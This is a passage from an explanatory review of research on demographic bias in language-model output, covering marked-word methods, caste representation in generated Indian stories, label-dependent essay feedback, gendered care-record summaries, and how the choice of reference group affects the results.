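One objection is that anyone who writes a prompt such as "Describe an Asian woman" is asking for text about the group. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that every description came from a prompt with an explicit label.

The objection explains why the descriptions of the groups differ, but not why they differ in these ways. The prompts for White men also named a race and a gender, yet "heritage" and "culture" did not become typical of descriptions of White people. Naming a group also does not require the model to mention resilience rather than, say, a sense of humor.

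Cheng and colleagues found further evidence in stories, generating 30 for each of the 15 groups. Apart from the labels, the only distinguishing words for unmarked groups were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian characters featured martial arts. The words "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard" distinguished marked groups, especially women of color. A story needs a plot, so the model had more to write about than the group label. But these prompts also named the group, and 30 stories per group is a small sample.

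The White label may also have unusual associations, because people rarely write phrases like "a White cartoonist". In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted racial labels into otherwise identical sentences and asked models to classify their sentiment. Most of the models they trained for the task were more likely to misclassify positive or neutral sentences as negative when the label was "White" than they were, on average, when it named other groups.

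Kohankhaki and colleagues think a more likely explanation for this than bias against White people is that texts which explicitly call someone White are unusual, though they did not test this directly. Something similar may affect generated descriptions. GPT-4's full White list included "privileges", a word more typical of discussions about race than of how White people usually describe themselves. The White condition therefore does not necessarily show how the model writes about someone whose race is unspecified.

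*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compared two ways of giving the label, direct instructions and an interview format in which the persona states their race and gender in answer to questions. The interview format produced fewer marked words in all five models.

When OLMo 2 32B was told in English to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8 percent of its self-descriptions were mostly in another language, compared with none in the interview format. This kind of language switching probably explains why "que", "la" and "mi" appear among the marked words for Hispanic men.

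ChatGPT refused to write a description in 67 to 100 percent of cases for four of the six prompts used by Cheng and colleagues. It never refused the other two, so its refusals depended on how the researchers phrased the request. Its answers to those two prompts still contained stereotypes, in patterns similar to GPT-4's.

### Caste and religion when the prompt leaves the group open

Another way to address the objection is to leave out the label and see which group the model writes about. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* did this with 7,200 stories by GPT-4 Turbo about births, weddings and deaths in India. Each prompt named one of four states: Rajasthan, Odisha, Tamil Nadu or Uttar Pradesh. Half of the prompts asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant, but did not name a caste.

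Each prompt had three versions. The first asked for a story without supplying earlier ones. The other two supplied the previous stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. The researchers generated 100 stories for each combination of ritual, state and prompt version. They identified the caste or religion in each story by hand and compared the results with official population figures.

With the first version, the model heavily overrepresented the General castes, which are the groups outside India's official categories for disadvantaged communities. In birth stories, their share exceeded their share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In death stories, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh.

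Asking for another or a different story did not help consistently. In Rajasthan, asking for "another" birth story left the General castes underrepresented, but in Uttar Pradesh they remained overrepresented in birth stories by as much as 43 points even with these prompts.

The mix of religions changed less. With the first version, Hindus were overrepresented in every state and for every ritual, and the other versions made little difference except in Odisha, where more stories featured tribal rituals but called the people "tribal" without naming a tribe. Odisha also had the most invented caste names, which appeared in 18.2 percent of stories, compared with 2.4 percent in Uttar Pradesh.

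Marriages between castes were far more common in the wedding stories than in real life. The researchers suggest that the model may assign the bride's and groom's castes independently. If three groups make up 30, 50 and 20 percent of a population, independent assignment would produce a mixed couple 62 percent of the time. The actual rate is much lower because most people marry within their caste. The rates in the stories were largely consistent with independent assignment, which suggests that the caste labels mostly did not reflect how caste affects marriage.

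The paper calls the overall pattern "winner-take-all", meaning that a group that is somewhat more common in the training data becomes almost the only one in the output. Muslims make up 14 percent of India's population and there is plenty of text about them online, yet they almost never appeared in the output. The winner-take-all hypothesis is reasonable, but the researchers could not examine the training data, and census figures are a poor substitute for it. For example, most online text about weddings in Rajasthan may already be about Hindu weddings.

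van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, found a similar pattern in 1.5 million descriptions of workers from four models. Compared with US labor statistics, the models narrowed each occupation toward one dominant demographic profile. For example, they portrayed nearly all housekeepers as Hispanic.

The caste study also used the z-score, but to compare the three versions of the prompt. "Respected" and "revered" were more typical of death stories from the first version, which also featured more General castes. The versions differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that the model described those castes more respectfully. A direct test would compare stories about different castes from the same version.

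### Do the patterns persist in newer models?

The closest replication is *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, which used the same 15 groups with five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The next table compares some of the most frequent marked words from that study with GPT-4's from 2023.

| Group | GPT-4, 2023 | Five open models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | strength, resilience, beautiful, crown | strength, resilience, justice, ancestors |
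| Asian women | petite, delicate, silky, golden | petite, delicate, heritage, golden |
| Middle Eastern women | hijab, modest, flowing, intricate | faith, heritage, traditions, warmth |
| Latina women | vibrant, curves, rhythm, indigenous | vibrant, proud, heritage, warm |

The themes are largely the same, although the 2025 words for Middle Eastern and Latina women focus less on clothing and bodies. The replication also found that descriptions within the nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern groups varied less in meaning than those within other groups, which supports the claim that the models portray some groups more repetitively. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions, cites other research in which "immigrant" and "kimchi" marked personas of Asian people.

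Larger models did not do better. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B had the most marked words and the least variety, while OLMo 2 7B performed best.

The 2026 evidence on leading commercial models is less direct because it comes from stories. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) prompted 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with one attribute of a story's main character and let the models choose the rest. The prompts covered 79 attribute values, 36 situations and 10 languages, and produced about 650,000 stories. Other language models then recorded each character's job, religion, education and other attributes.

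The researchers looked for pairs of attributes in which specifying one made the other at least twice as common as usual. They found 784 such pairs across all languages combined and asked 247 people in Britain whether each reinforced a harmful stereotype. The raters judged 118 of them harmful. Every model produced harmful pairs, ranging from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. All 23 models gave nonbinary characters jobs in the arts unusually often. In 12 models, characters who worked in business, finance or law were unusually likely to be Jewish.

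The requirement that an attribute be twice as common can hide stereotypes. Le Jeune and colleagues report that only six models linked administrative jobs to women. But about 60 percent of GPT-5.4's characters were women. Even if every administrative assistant in its stories were a woman, women would be only 1.67 times as common as usual, so the test could not detect the link. When an attribute is rare, the ratio can instead exaggerate a link. One model's link between children and asexuality had a ratio of 116.7, probably because the model almost never described anyone as asexual.

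These results concern attributes rather than distinguishing words, so they cannot show whether "resilience" is still typical of these models' descriptions of Black women. They show that newer models still make stereotyped choices when the task leaves the choice to them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7 percent on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, so recognizing a stereotype in a test is different from avoiding it in a story.

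Gender differences also persist in stories written for sons and daughters. Across the models that Muthukumarana and colleagues tested, words for assertiveness were 18.9 percent more frequent in stories for sons than in stories for daughters, and words for sociability were 14.4 percent less frequent. The ratio of agency words to communion words was 16 percent higher for sons. This last difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about 49 percent, so the pattern is not limited to old or small models.

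### Stories in other languages

Muthukumarana and colleagues used only English but varied the family's country of origin. For all 35 countries, stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words. Agency words were only 0.4 percent more frequent for sons when the prompt mentioned the Philippines, but about 16 percent more frequent when it mentioned Iran.

Changing the language of the prompt can change which stereotypes a model produces. About half of the harmful links in *StereoTales* appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as having little education. Models linked rural life to illiteracy almost exclusively in languages associated with developing countries. Other links, such as the one between women and administrative jobs, appeared in all ten languages.

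The British raters may have missed stereotypes that are harmful mainly in other countries, so the counts for other languages are probably too low. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful links, while an instruction to create diverse and inclusive characters did not.

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied the z-score with a Dirichlet prior to children's stories in eight languages. Three small open models wrote 349,920 bedtime stories for a six-year-old girl, boy or child. The prompts also varied the parent's role, nationality, religion and social class.

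In stories by Qwen 3 8B, "forest" and "river" were more typical of boys, and "kitchen" and "garden" of girls. "Diligent" and "market" distinguished working-class families, while "creative" distinguished wealthy ones. In both larger models, words about caring and relationships were more common in stories for girls in every language.

Other patterns transferred less well. Llama 3.1 8B's gender differences in English were not much like those in several other languages, while Qwen's were fairly consistent. An English test would therefore be a poor guide to Llama's behavior in other languages.

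The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed almost no gender difference in most categories. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited vocabulary and generic plots, so a short list of distinguishing words does not necessarily mean a model is fairer.

These word lists also depend on another model, Qwen 3 14B, which Ouyang and colleagues used to pick out adjectives, settings and cultural references. They then calculated z-scores for those words rather than for the full text. Human reviewers judged that the stories at least partly supported about 86 percent of the selected words, but the reviewers relied on translation tools for languages they did not know. The Swahili results are particularly uncertain because only 49 percent of the stories passed an automatic check that they were in Swahili.

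## Results when the model responds to the same material

A word difference is stronger evidence of differential treatment when it comes from a matched design, in which the model responds to the same material in every condition, than when it comes from free descriptions. Descriptions of an Asian woman and a White man will differ because the prompts ask for different people. When the model gives feedback on the same essay, the strengths and mistakes are the same whoever is said to have written it, so they can't explain a difference in the feedback.

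Identical input also lets researchers check for omissions. If a care record lists a chest infection, for example, they can check whether the summary mentions it. They can't do this when the model invents a character, because there are no source facts to leave out.

### Feedback on the same essays

Tan and colleagues asked four models to comment on each of their 600 essays, once with no description of the student and once with each of twelve one-sentence descriptions. They used the resulting 31,200 responses to study eight attributes. The table shows about half of the words on each list, with the comparison in brackets.

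| Attribute | Words students see more | Words students see less |
|---|---|---|
| Low achievement (high achievement) | should, try, spelling, explain, avoid, correct, error, grammar, unclear, vague | consider, enhance, potential, strengthen, great, nuanced, compelling, exploring, excellent, depth |
| English learner (no attribute) | formal, language, spelling, remember, correct, vocabulary, English, verb, apostrophe, tense | consider, evidence, argument, specific, claim, strengthen, potential, reasoning, counterargument, detail |
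| Learning disability (no attribute) | try, help, great, let's, we, start, easier, break down, shorter, simpler | consider, rephrasing, statement, formal, reasoning, specific, vague, compelling, analysis, argument |
| Black (White) | importance, great, our, experience, excellent, diverse, stereotype, systemic, historical, powerful | should, support, specific, correct, spelling, evidence, claim, unclear, formal, grammar |
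| Hispanic (White) | value, formal, cultural, family, experience, English, polished, language, vocabulary, respect | evidence, specific, claim, support, argument, directly, error, proofread, counterargument, reasoning |
| Asian (White) | culture, value, respect, diverse, formal, academic, English, mindful, polished, education | should, directly, claim, specific, proofread, evidence, counterargument, vague, unclear, confusing |
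| Female (male) | consider, may, respectful, we, love, you, I, empathy, wonderful, feel | try, good, specific, why, explain, proofread, example, claim, detail, data |
| Unmotivated (motivated) | let's, try, you, great, why, start, interesting, explain, love, convincing | consider, rephrasing, clarity, strengthen, correct, grammatical, structure, academic, nuanced, demonstrate |

A word was listed only if it had a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96, occurred at least 30 times, and was significant in more than one model. The researchers then merged near-synonyms and kept the top 20 words on each side. Requiring significance in more than one model excludes many chance results. Of 1,000 words with no real difference, only about 7 would be significant in the same direction in at least two of the four models.

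Tan and colleagues call each pattern a "marked pedagogy", a shift in how the model teaches when the prompt labels the student. Students labeled as low achievers got short corrections, while those labeled as high achievers got invitations to "consider" and "strengthen". The researchers connect several of the other word lists to habits that earlier studies found in human teachers, who tend to overpraise minority students and withhold criticism from them, partly for fear of seeming racist.

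In individual comments, GPT-4o told both Hispanic and Asian students to capitalize "I", but it linked the rule to "correct writing style in English" for a Hispanic student and to "self-respect" for an Asian student. GPT-3.5 told a female student that community service could "benefit girls like us".

The word lists do not support all of the paper's conclusions. Tan and colleagues write that feedback for English learners and for Black, Hispanic and Asian students assumed limited English. But "spelling", "grammar", "correct" and "formal" were all less common for Black students than for White students, and little on the list except "polished" supports the claim for Black students. They also write that unmotivated students received less constructive criticism, but feedback in that condition more often used "explain", "why", "specific" and "convincing", which usually appear in requests for a better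 argument.

### The concentration measure

Because z-scores do not show how much of the feedback changed, Tan and colleagues defined a concentration measure for each attribute:

concentration = 100 × (uses of the attribute's 20 "see more" words) / (all words in the feedback, leaving out stopwords and essay-topic words)

Stopwords are very common words such as "the". If a response has 50 words left after removing stopwords, and 2 of them are on the Black list, its concentration for that list is 4 percent. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each label raised the concentration, holding constant the essay's score, the student's real characteristics, the topic and the model.

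| Attribute | Concentration with no attribute (%) | Increase with the label (percentage points) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low achievement | 10.6 | 2.4 | 22% |
| English learner | 4.9 | 3.8 | 78% |
| Learning disability | 3.3 | 3.3 | 102% |
| Black | 1.0 | 1.9 | 180% |
| Hispanic | 1.7 | 2.0 | 118% |
| Asian | 2.4 | 1.4 | 59% |
| Female | 6.1 | 0.6 | 9% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8 | 4.3 | 73% |

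The 180 percent increase for Black students amounts to about two extra words from the list in every hundred. The increase for English learners is about four words in every hundred, but this is a relative increase of less than 90 percent because the models already used many of those words for everyone.

The baseline figures are hard to compare across attributes. Tan told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that the ordinary feedback was rather discouraging and focused on corrections, which would fit the 10.6 percent baseline for the low-achievement list. But that list also includes "good", "support", "provide" and "focus", which any teacher might use, so a high baseline does not by itself show disapproval.

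The labels often had about ten times the effect of the student's real characteristics or the quality of the essay. Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, concludes that the effects of labels can outweigh the quality of students' writing. This comparison favors the labels, because the researchers chose the 20 words based on how their frequency changed with the label. A fairer test would add a second list of the 20 words that best separate feedback on strong essays from feedback on weak ones, and compare the effects of labels and essay quality on both lists.

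### Choosing and measuring words on the same feedback

Tan and colleagues measured the concentration of each word list in the same feedback from which they chose the words. This tends to produce an increase in concentration even if the label has no effect.

Suppose the feedback in conditions A and B uses 1,000 different words, all with the same true rate in both conditions. Each condition has 100,000 tokens, so each word should occur about 100 times. By chance, some words will occur more often in A than in B. The 20 words with the highest z-scores will average about 117 uses in A and 83 in B, so their concentration will be 2.34 percent in A and 1.66 percent in B. The feedback in A then appears to use these "marked" words 41 percent more, even though the label had no effect.

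Holding out half of the essays solves the problem:

1. Divide the 600 essays at random into two halves, keeping all the responses to an essay together.
2. Choose the 20 words using only the first half, including any decisions about topic words and synonyms.
3. Measure the concentration of those words in the second half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

In the example, the 20 words would fall back to about 2 percent in both conditions of the second half. If a gap remained in a real study, the choice of words could not have caused it. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends such a split for any study that derives its measure from the texts it analyzes, because the second half works like a fresh experiment. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, recommend the same split when a language model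 proposes the differences between two sets of texts. They add that people should label the texts to confirm what the differences are.

Selection probably explains only a small part of the main results. The false gap shrinks as words become more frequent, and with 1,000 uses per word it would be about 11 percent instead of 41. For most attributes, only about half of that gap would appear in the table, because Tan and colleagues did not use the baseline feedback to choose the words. The exceptions are English learners and students with a learning disability, whose words they chose by comparison with the baseline. Even the full 11 percent gap could not account for increases of 78 or 102 percent, but the 9 percent increase for female students is much less secure.

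### Whether the word lists are stable

Tan and colleagues varied the number of essays. With 300 essays, an average of about 90 percent of the top 20 words were significant, and with 600, all 20 were. They concluded that their sample was large enough to reveal reliable differences.

But this share rises with sample size because z-scores grow with the amount of text. A word with a z-score of 0.9 in 100 essays would reach about 2.2 in 600 if its rates stayed the same, though it would be no more distinctive. Ranking words by z-score also puts the significant words at the top of the list. Among 1,000 words with no real difference between conditions, about 25 would pass the cutoff in each direction in a single comparison, which is enough to fill a top-20 list.

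A better check would be to make lists from two separate sets of 300 essays and count the words that appear in both lists. The researchers did find that the themes had settled by 300 essays. That finding is more useful than the share of significant words, and it suggests that half of the essays would be enough for choosing words in a split design.

The word lists for the essays on community service and on the landform on Mars overlapped by 63 to 72 percent for the learning-needs and motivation attributes, but by only 24 to 38 percent for race and gender. If these are shares of 20 words, the race and gender lists had only about five to eight words in common across the two topics. Tan and colleagues counted only exact matches, and they note that many of the other words were near-synonyms.

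The low overlap has at least two possible explanations. The assignment may affect which stereotypes appear, since an essay about community service gives a model more openings to mention leadership or family responsibilities than an essay about Mars. Or the identity labels may have weaker effects, which would make the lists noisier even if the topic did not matter. Comparing lists from random halves that each contain both topics would help distinguish them. If those lists also overlapped by only about 30 percent, noise would be enough to explain the result. For now, the themes for race and gender are more trustworthy than the particular words, but two assignments are too few to show that they hold for school writing in general.

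Names had weaker effects than labels, but names associated with Black Americans, such as Lakisha, still raised the concentration of words from the Black list. Non-White or non-male names also modestly raised the concentration of words from the learning-disability and unmotivated lists. If that result holds up, it matters more than the extra uses of "powerful", because it would mean that a name alone can lead the model to give a student simpler feedback.

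### Summaries of the same care records

Students read the essay feedback, so a model may have changed only how it addressed them. A summary written for a professional avoids this problem. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) studied social workers' descriptions of 617 older people receiving care in London. Llama 3 produced a male and a female version of each description, and four models summarized both versions under six different length limits, so each model wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender.

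Rickman counted a word as different only if it passed two tests: a chi-square test corrected for multiple comparisons, and a regression that compared versions of the same record. The table gives the number of words that passed and some examples. For each example, the first count is for the gender named in the column heading.

| Model | Words that differed | More for women | More for men |
|---|---|---|---|
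| BART (2019) | 21 | emotional (33 against 6), wellbeing (27 against 7), disable (18 against 0) | deteriorate (77 against 32), nurse (74 against 34) |
| T5 (2019) | 2 | None | happy (472 against 346), gardening (25 against 0) |
| Gemma 7B (2024) | 34 | text (5,042 against 2,726), describe (3,295 against 1,764), despite (753 against 478) | require (1,845 against 1,498), unable (373 against 276), complex (167 against 105), disabled (18 against 1) |
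| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 0 | None | None |

Gemma often began a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes", while the matching man's summary began with his condition. In one pair, the man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". Rickman checked whether the models had invented the men's diagnoses by searching for 54 medical terms in every record and summary. Nearly 1.6 million checks found only 18 invented terms, so Gemma was mainly leaving conditions out of the women's summaries.

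The overall difference in health content was modest. For men, Gemma used about 5 percent more physical health terms (15,065 against 14,391) and about 8 percent more mental health terms. Some of this gap may come from the opening phrases, since "The text describes" leaves less room for diagnoses when a summary has a maximum length. Comparing only the summaries with no length limit would test this.

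Differences in individual words also require cautious interpretation. Rickman reads "unable" as a sign that Gemma was more direct about men's disabilities, but "able" was also more common for men (848 uses against 689). The smaller counts may come from very few people. Each model summarized every record six times, so three records could account for all 18 uses of "disable" in BART's summaries of women, and the regression does not rule this out. The finding for Gemma's use of "text" is much more secure, because the word appeared more than once per summary on average for women.

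Rickman also points out that an important difference can fail a significance test. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that was not significant. In one pair, BART wrote that the woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" and left this out for an otherwise identical man. A single sentence like that could influence a care manager, but no care managers read the summaries in this study, so the effect on services is an inference.

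Llama 3's summaries of the real records did not differ by gender, which is encouraging. Rickman found the same pattern in about 400 synthetic case notes, where Gemma's summaries differed by gender and Llama 3's did not. But Llama 3 had also cleaned up and gender-swapped the real records, so it was summarizing text it had rewritten. Repeating the test with records prepared by another model would show whether this made Llama 3's summaries differ less.

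### Evidence from newer models

Tan and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, as did Rickman. Two studies extend the comparison to models released in 2025, but neither ranks individual words by z-score.

In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) collected feedback on 600 other student essays and used text embeddings to measure how much the comments differed in meaning. The prompt described the writer as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school, or Alex at a mixed school. These descriptions significantly changed the feedback from GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, but not from Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. The effect was small for GPT-5 mini and large for Llama 3 8B.

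Du and colleagues also resubmitted 300 unchanged essays to see how much the feedback varied by chance, and found negligible differences. The study by Tan and colleagues lacks this useful control. However, the cue changed the name, the pronoun and the type of school together, so gender may not explain the whole effect. If the comments addressed the student as "Emily" or "John", the names themselves would also add to the difference in word frequencies.

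In a second experiment, Du and colleagues changed gendered words inside the essays. Replacing male words with female ones shifted the feedback from all six models, while the reverse had almost no effect. Because the paired essays are no longer identical, feedback that repeats "cowgirls" from one version and "cowboys" from the other will differ even if the advice is the same. The experiment also used different essays for each direction, which may explain the asymmetry.

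Du and colleagues conclude that models gave girls more directive feedback and boys more autonomy, but the supporting figures are weak. GPT-4o mini scored 28.0 for boys and 27.1 for girls on language that supports autonomy, in samples taken from groups of texts that had already separated by gender. With no gender specified, it scored lower still, at 25.5. Tan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their own models, with "consider" and "may" more common for girls and "try" more common for boys. It is unclear from these studies which gender receives more directive feedback.

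*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whole conversations. Five AI tutors taught math, physics and chemistry to the same simulated student, and only the description of the student given to the tutor changed. Another model judged each of the tutor's turns, for example on whether it gave away the answer or broke the problem into steps. This measures teaching behavior more directly than word counts do, but the conversations match exactly only at the start, because the student's replies change once the tutor's first message does.

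First language and immigration background produced larger gaps than gender or family income, and more capable tutors were not consistently fairer. Zhao and colleagues measured the gaps on a scale from 0, where there is no consistent difference, to 1, where every question with a difference favored the same group. The largest gap, averaged over five measures of teaching, was 0.28, for a DeepSeek-R1 model teaching physics to students with different first languages. GPT-5-mini had a gap of 0.21 in the same comparison.

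These averages ignore the direction of each difference, so they do not show which group received better teaching, and random differences do not cancel out. If the label had no effect and the scores differed on 60 questions, the expected value would still be about 0.10 to 0.12, roughly the level that Zhao and colleagues treat as meaningful. The largest gaps are well above that level, but many of the smaller ones may be noise, especially for GPT-5-mini, which had only 150 physics questions.

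### Personalization and unequal treatment

Two students who hand in the same essay may still need different help. Tan and colleagues write that adapting to a student may be better than ignoring who the student is, and they do not argue for identical feedback. Their prompt asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", so it is unsurprising that the models used the description of the student. That does not explain why describing a student as "Black" should lead to feedback that says less about evidence and more about "systemic" issues.

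Whether an adaptation is appropriate depends first on whether the attribute is relevant to the task. An English learner designation is relevant because a student learning English may benefit from an explanation of verb tenses, where another student would need only a correction. Race and gender give no information about whether an argument needs more evidence.

The Hechinger Report notes that many educators believe students are more engaged when feedback connects with their backgrounds, which is an argument for acknowledging identity. But a one-sentence label gives the model no information about the student's own experiences, so the model can only supply general ideas about the group. Tanya Baker, who directs the nonprofit National Writing Project, raised a concern with the outlet that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn".

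An English learner benefits when a model explains a verb tense and still asks for better evidence, but loses useful feedback when the explanation replaces that request. Concentration and z-scores cannot distinguish these cases, because extra grammar advice lowers the share of every other word. Counting the comments about argument and evidence on each essay would distinguish them.

The same distinction applies to learning disabilities. Feedback in simple words can be easier to use, but telling the student to write simpler sentences lowers the standard for the essay. GPT-4o did this when it suggested splitting a sentence into shorter ones. That might be good advice for the essay, but the models gave such advice more often when the learning disability label was present, even though the essays were the same.

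The experiment paired every essay with every description, so most of the descriptions were also false. The results therefore show how models respond to a label, but not how well the feedback would suit real English learners, whose essays may contain errors that deserve the extra attention.

Tan argues that a teacher adapts to what they know about each student, while a model applies one pattern to every student with the same label. This is plausible, but average word counts cannot establish it, because an average increase of 1.9 percentage points could come from small changes in every response or large changes in a minority of them. Teachers also respond to group membership. Evaristo's *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations* (2026) describes a study of nearly 1,000 US teachers that found small differences by race and gender in their feedback about students' math ability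 and effort. A fair comparison would give teachers and models the same essays and labels.

Telling models to treat everyone alike would not be enough, because some group differences matter. Wang and colleagues distinguish factual questions about group differences from questions of value. In feedback, whether English learners make more tense errors is a factual question, while how much attention a teacher should give those errors is a question of value. They also found that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognizing differences that matter. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models often can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. Prompting models to identify the relevant differences before deciding improved results across four benchmarks and ten models. This approach might help a writing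 tutor use a disability designation and disregard race, but the benchmarks tested decisions about fairness, not feedback on writing.

The care records avoid most of this difficulty. Rickman removed cases that would not be comparable if the gender were changed, such as those involving a mastectomy or domestic violence. In the remaining records, there is no obvious reason to mention a man's chest infection but leave out a woman's.

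## Choosing the group to compare against

A z-score comparing two conditions shows that the model used a word more in one than in the other, but not which condition differs from the model's usual behavior. If feedback for Black students mentions evidence less often than feedback for White students, the model may have mentioned it less than usual when the prompt said "Black", more than usual when the prompt said "White", or both.

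The next table extends the invented example about "evidence" to three groups and a baseline condition. Each condition has 100,000 tokens of feedback on the same essays, and the z-scores use no prior.

| Condition | Uses of "evidence" | z-score against White | z-score against the baseline | z-score against Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attribute | 300 | −3.78 | – | 0 |
| White | 400 | – | 3.78 | 3.78 |
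| Black | 300 | −3.78 | 0 | – |
| Hispanic | 360 | −1.46 | 2.34 | 2.34 |

The same counts for the word "evidence" give different results depending on the reference group. When the reference is White students, Black students see the word less, and there is no result for Hispanic students. If the baseline is used instead, White and Hispanic students see it more, and there is no result for Black students.

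Black and White students are treated unequally whichever reference the researcher uses, but the explanation changes. Comparing Black students with White students suggests that the model withholds advice from Black students. Comparing each group with the baseline, where the prompt doesn't mention race, shows that the model treats Black students the same as students whose race it isn't told, and gives White and Hispanic students extra advice. In this case, a school would have to delete "White" and "Hispanic" from its prompts to remove the inequality, because deleting "Black" would change nothing.

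A baseline lets the researcher split the log-odds ratio between two named groups into two parts:

(Black against White) = (Black against baseline) − (White against baseline)

In the example, −0.29 = 0 − 0.29, so the whole difference comes from the White label. The split works for log-odds ratios but not for z-scores, because each z-score has its own standard error.

### The comparison prompts in the feedback study

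Tan and colleagues generated feedback for the labeled groups, their comparison groups and the baseline, so their concentration measure can be split in the same way. For each prompt, the table shows the percentage-point change from the baseline in the share of words from the attribute's "see more" list. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Attribute and comparison | Change with the attribute | Change with the comparison | Gap between the two |
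|---|---|---|---|
| Low achievement (high achievement) | +2.37 | −4.25 | 6.62 |
| Black (White) | +1.87 | +0.35 | 1.52 |
| Hispanic (White) | +2.01 | +0.31 | 1.70 |
| Asian (White) | +1.44 | +0.32 | 1.11 |
| Female (male) | +0.58 | −0.35 | 0.93 |
| Unmotivated (motivated) | +4.26 | +0.96 | 3.30 |

About 64 percent of the achievement gap comes from the comparison prompt, which describes a high achiever. Words such as "spelling", "correct" and "unclear" made up 10.6 percent of ordinary feedback, 13.0 percent of feedback for low achievers and 6.4 percent for high achievers. The list therefore mostly reflects words the models use less when the prompt describes an excellent student. This is partly because neither prompt describes a typical student. One student "does not meet academic standards" and the other "exceeds academic standards". A student who meets the standards would have been a more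 natural reference.

The race comparisons have the opposite problem, because comparing two named groups subtracts any effect their labels share. Naming the student as White raised the "Black" vocabulary by 34 percent and the "Hispanic" vocabulary by 18 percent. Tan and colleagues suggest that any racial label elicits some language about identity. Comparing named groups therefore puts the effect of the Black label at 1.52 points, when the change from ordinary feedback was 1.87. Similarly, calling a student motivated made the feedback somewhat more like the encouraging feedback for unmotivated students.

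The comparison figures are probably a little too low, because the words were chosen and measured on the same feedback, which favors words that happened to be rare in the comparison condition. The true rise with the White label may therefore be slightly above 0.35 points. The fall for male students is about 6 percent of the baseline, and selection alone could produce a fall of roughly that size if each word occurred about 1,000 times. The 40 percent fall for high achievers is much too large to be explained by selection alone.

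More importantly, the study measured only the "see more" lists in the baseline feedback. The claim that models withhold criticism from Black students rests largely on the "see less" list, which includes "evidence", "claim" and "specific". According to the paper, feedback for White students more often discouraged first-person writing and stressed objectivity, so labeling a student White may have made these words more frequent than usual. Measuring the "see less" list in the baseline feedback, which the researchers have already generated, would show whether it did.

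The lists for English learners and students with a learning disability measure something different, because the researchers compared those students with the baseline. Some of the differences may come from describing the student at all. Adding a condition such as "The student is a native speaker of English" would show how much of the English learner list depends on describing the student as an English learner.

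### Why researchers use White and male references

Cheng and colleagues compared other groups with White people and men because those two groups tend to be the default in English texts. They cite research finding that the concept of a person in web text is closer to the concept of a man than to that of a woman, and that models trained on web data equate being American with being White. They also note that the defaults differ in other places and languages.

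News text supports the idea that writers label some groups more than others. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025), in *Introducing MARB*, counted racial labels in a 20-billion-word collection of online news. Out of every 1,000 uses of "woman", about 16 had "Black" in front and about 5 had "white". The United States has roughly five times as many White residents as Black residents, so relative to population, writers labeled Black women by race about 17 times as often as White women.

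The case is weaker for some other groups. "White woman" was about 20 times as common as "Hispanic woman", far more than the difference in population would explain. On this measure, White women are the more marked group. However, the study counted only one label per group, and journalists may prefer "Latina" or a nationality.

Another way to look for a default is to see which group a model resembles when the prompt names none. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared models' judgments with those of human annotators. All the models agreed most with White and college-educated annotators. Agreement was higher with White than with Black annotators by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. The gender gaps were below 0.01, so the models showed no male default.

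In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to infer who had written 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and got a different result for gender. Models that guessed a race overwhelmingly chose White, and most models guessed male much more often than female. GPT-4.1 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. But the prompt asked for a guess, and a model may make no such assumption in ordinary use.

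There is reasonable support for treating White as the default in English, but the evidence for men is mixed. In other languages, the default has to be chosen to fit the setting. Le Jeune and colleagues chose an unmarked geographic origin and religion for each of their ten prompt languages before running the tests. They predicted that models would produce fewer harmful associations about that default group in its own language than in other languages, and more about local minorities.

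Cheng and colleagues list as a limitation that the default must be defined in advance. With a baseline, a researcher can instead test which condition is the default by comparing every named condition with the baseline across the whole vocabulary. The closest condition is the best candidate for the model's default on that task. In the feedback study, ordinary feedback was closer to the feedback for low achievers than to that for high achievers, at least on the low-achievement list, even though the study treats low achievement as the marked condition.

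### Problems with using a dominant group as the reference

Sociologists also tend to use White people and men as reference groups. Johfre and Freese (2021), in *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, examined tables in two leading journals and found that 92 percent of those with a race variable used a reference group that included White people. Of the tables with a gender variable, 76 percent used men. Half of the race tables and 79 percent of the gender tables did not state the reference group, so readers had to guess it or search the text.

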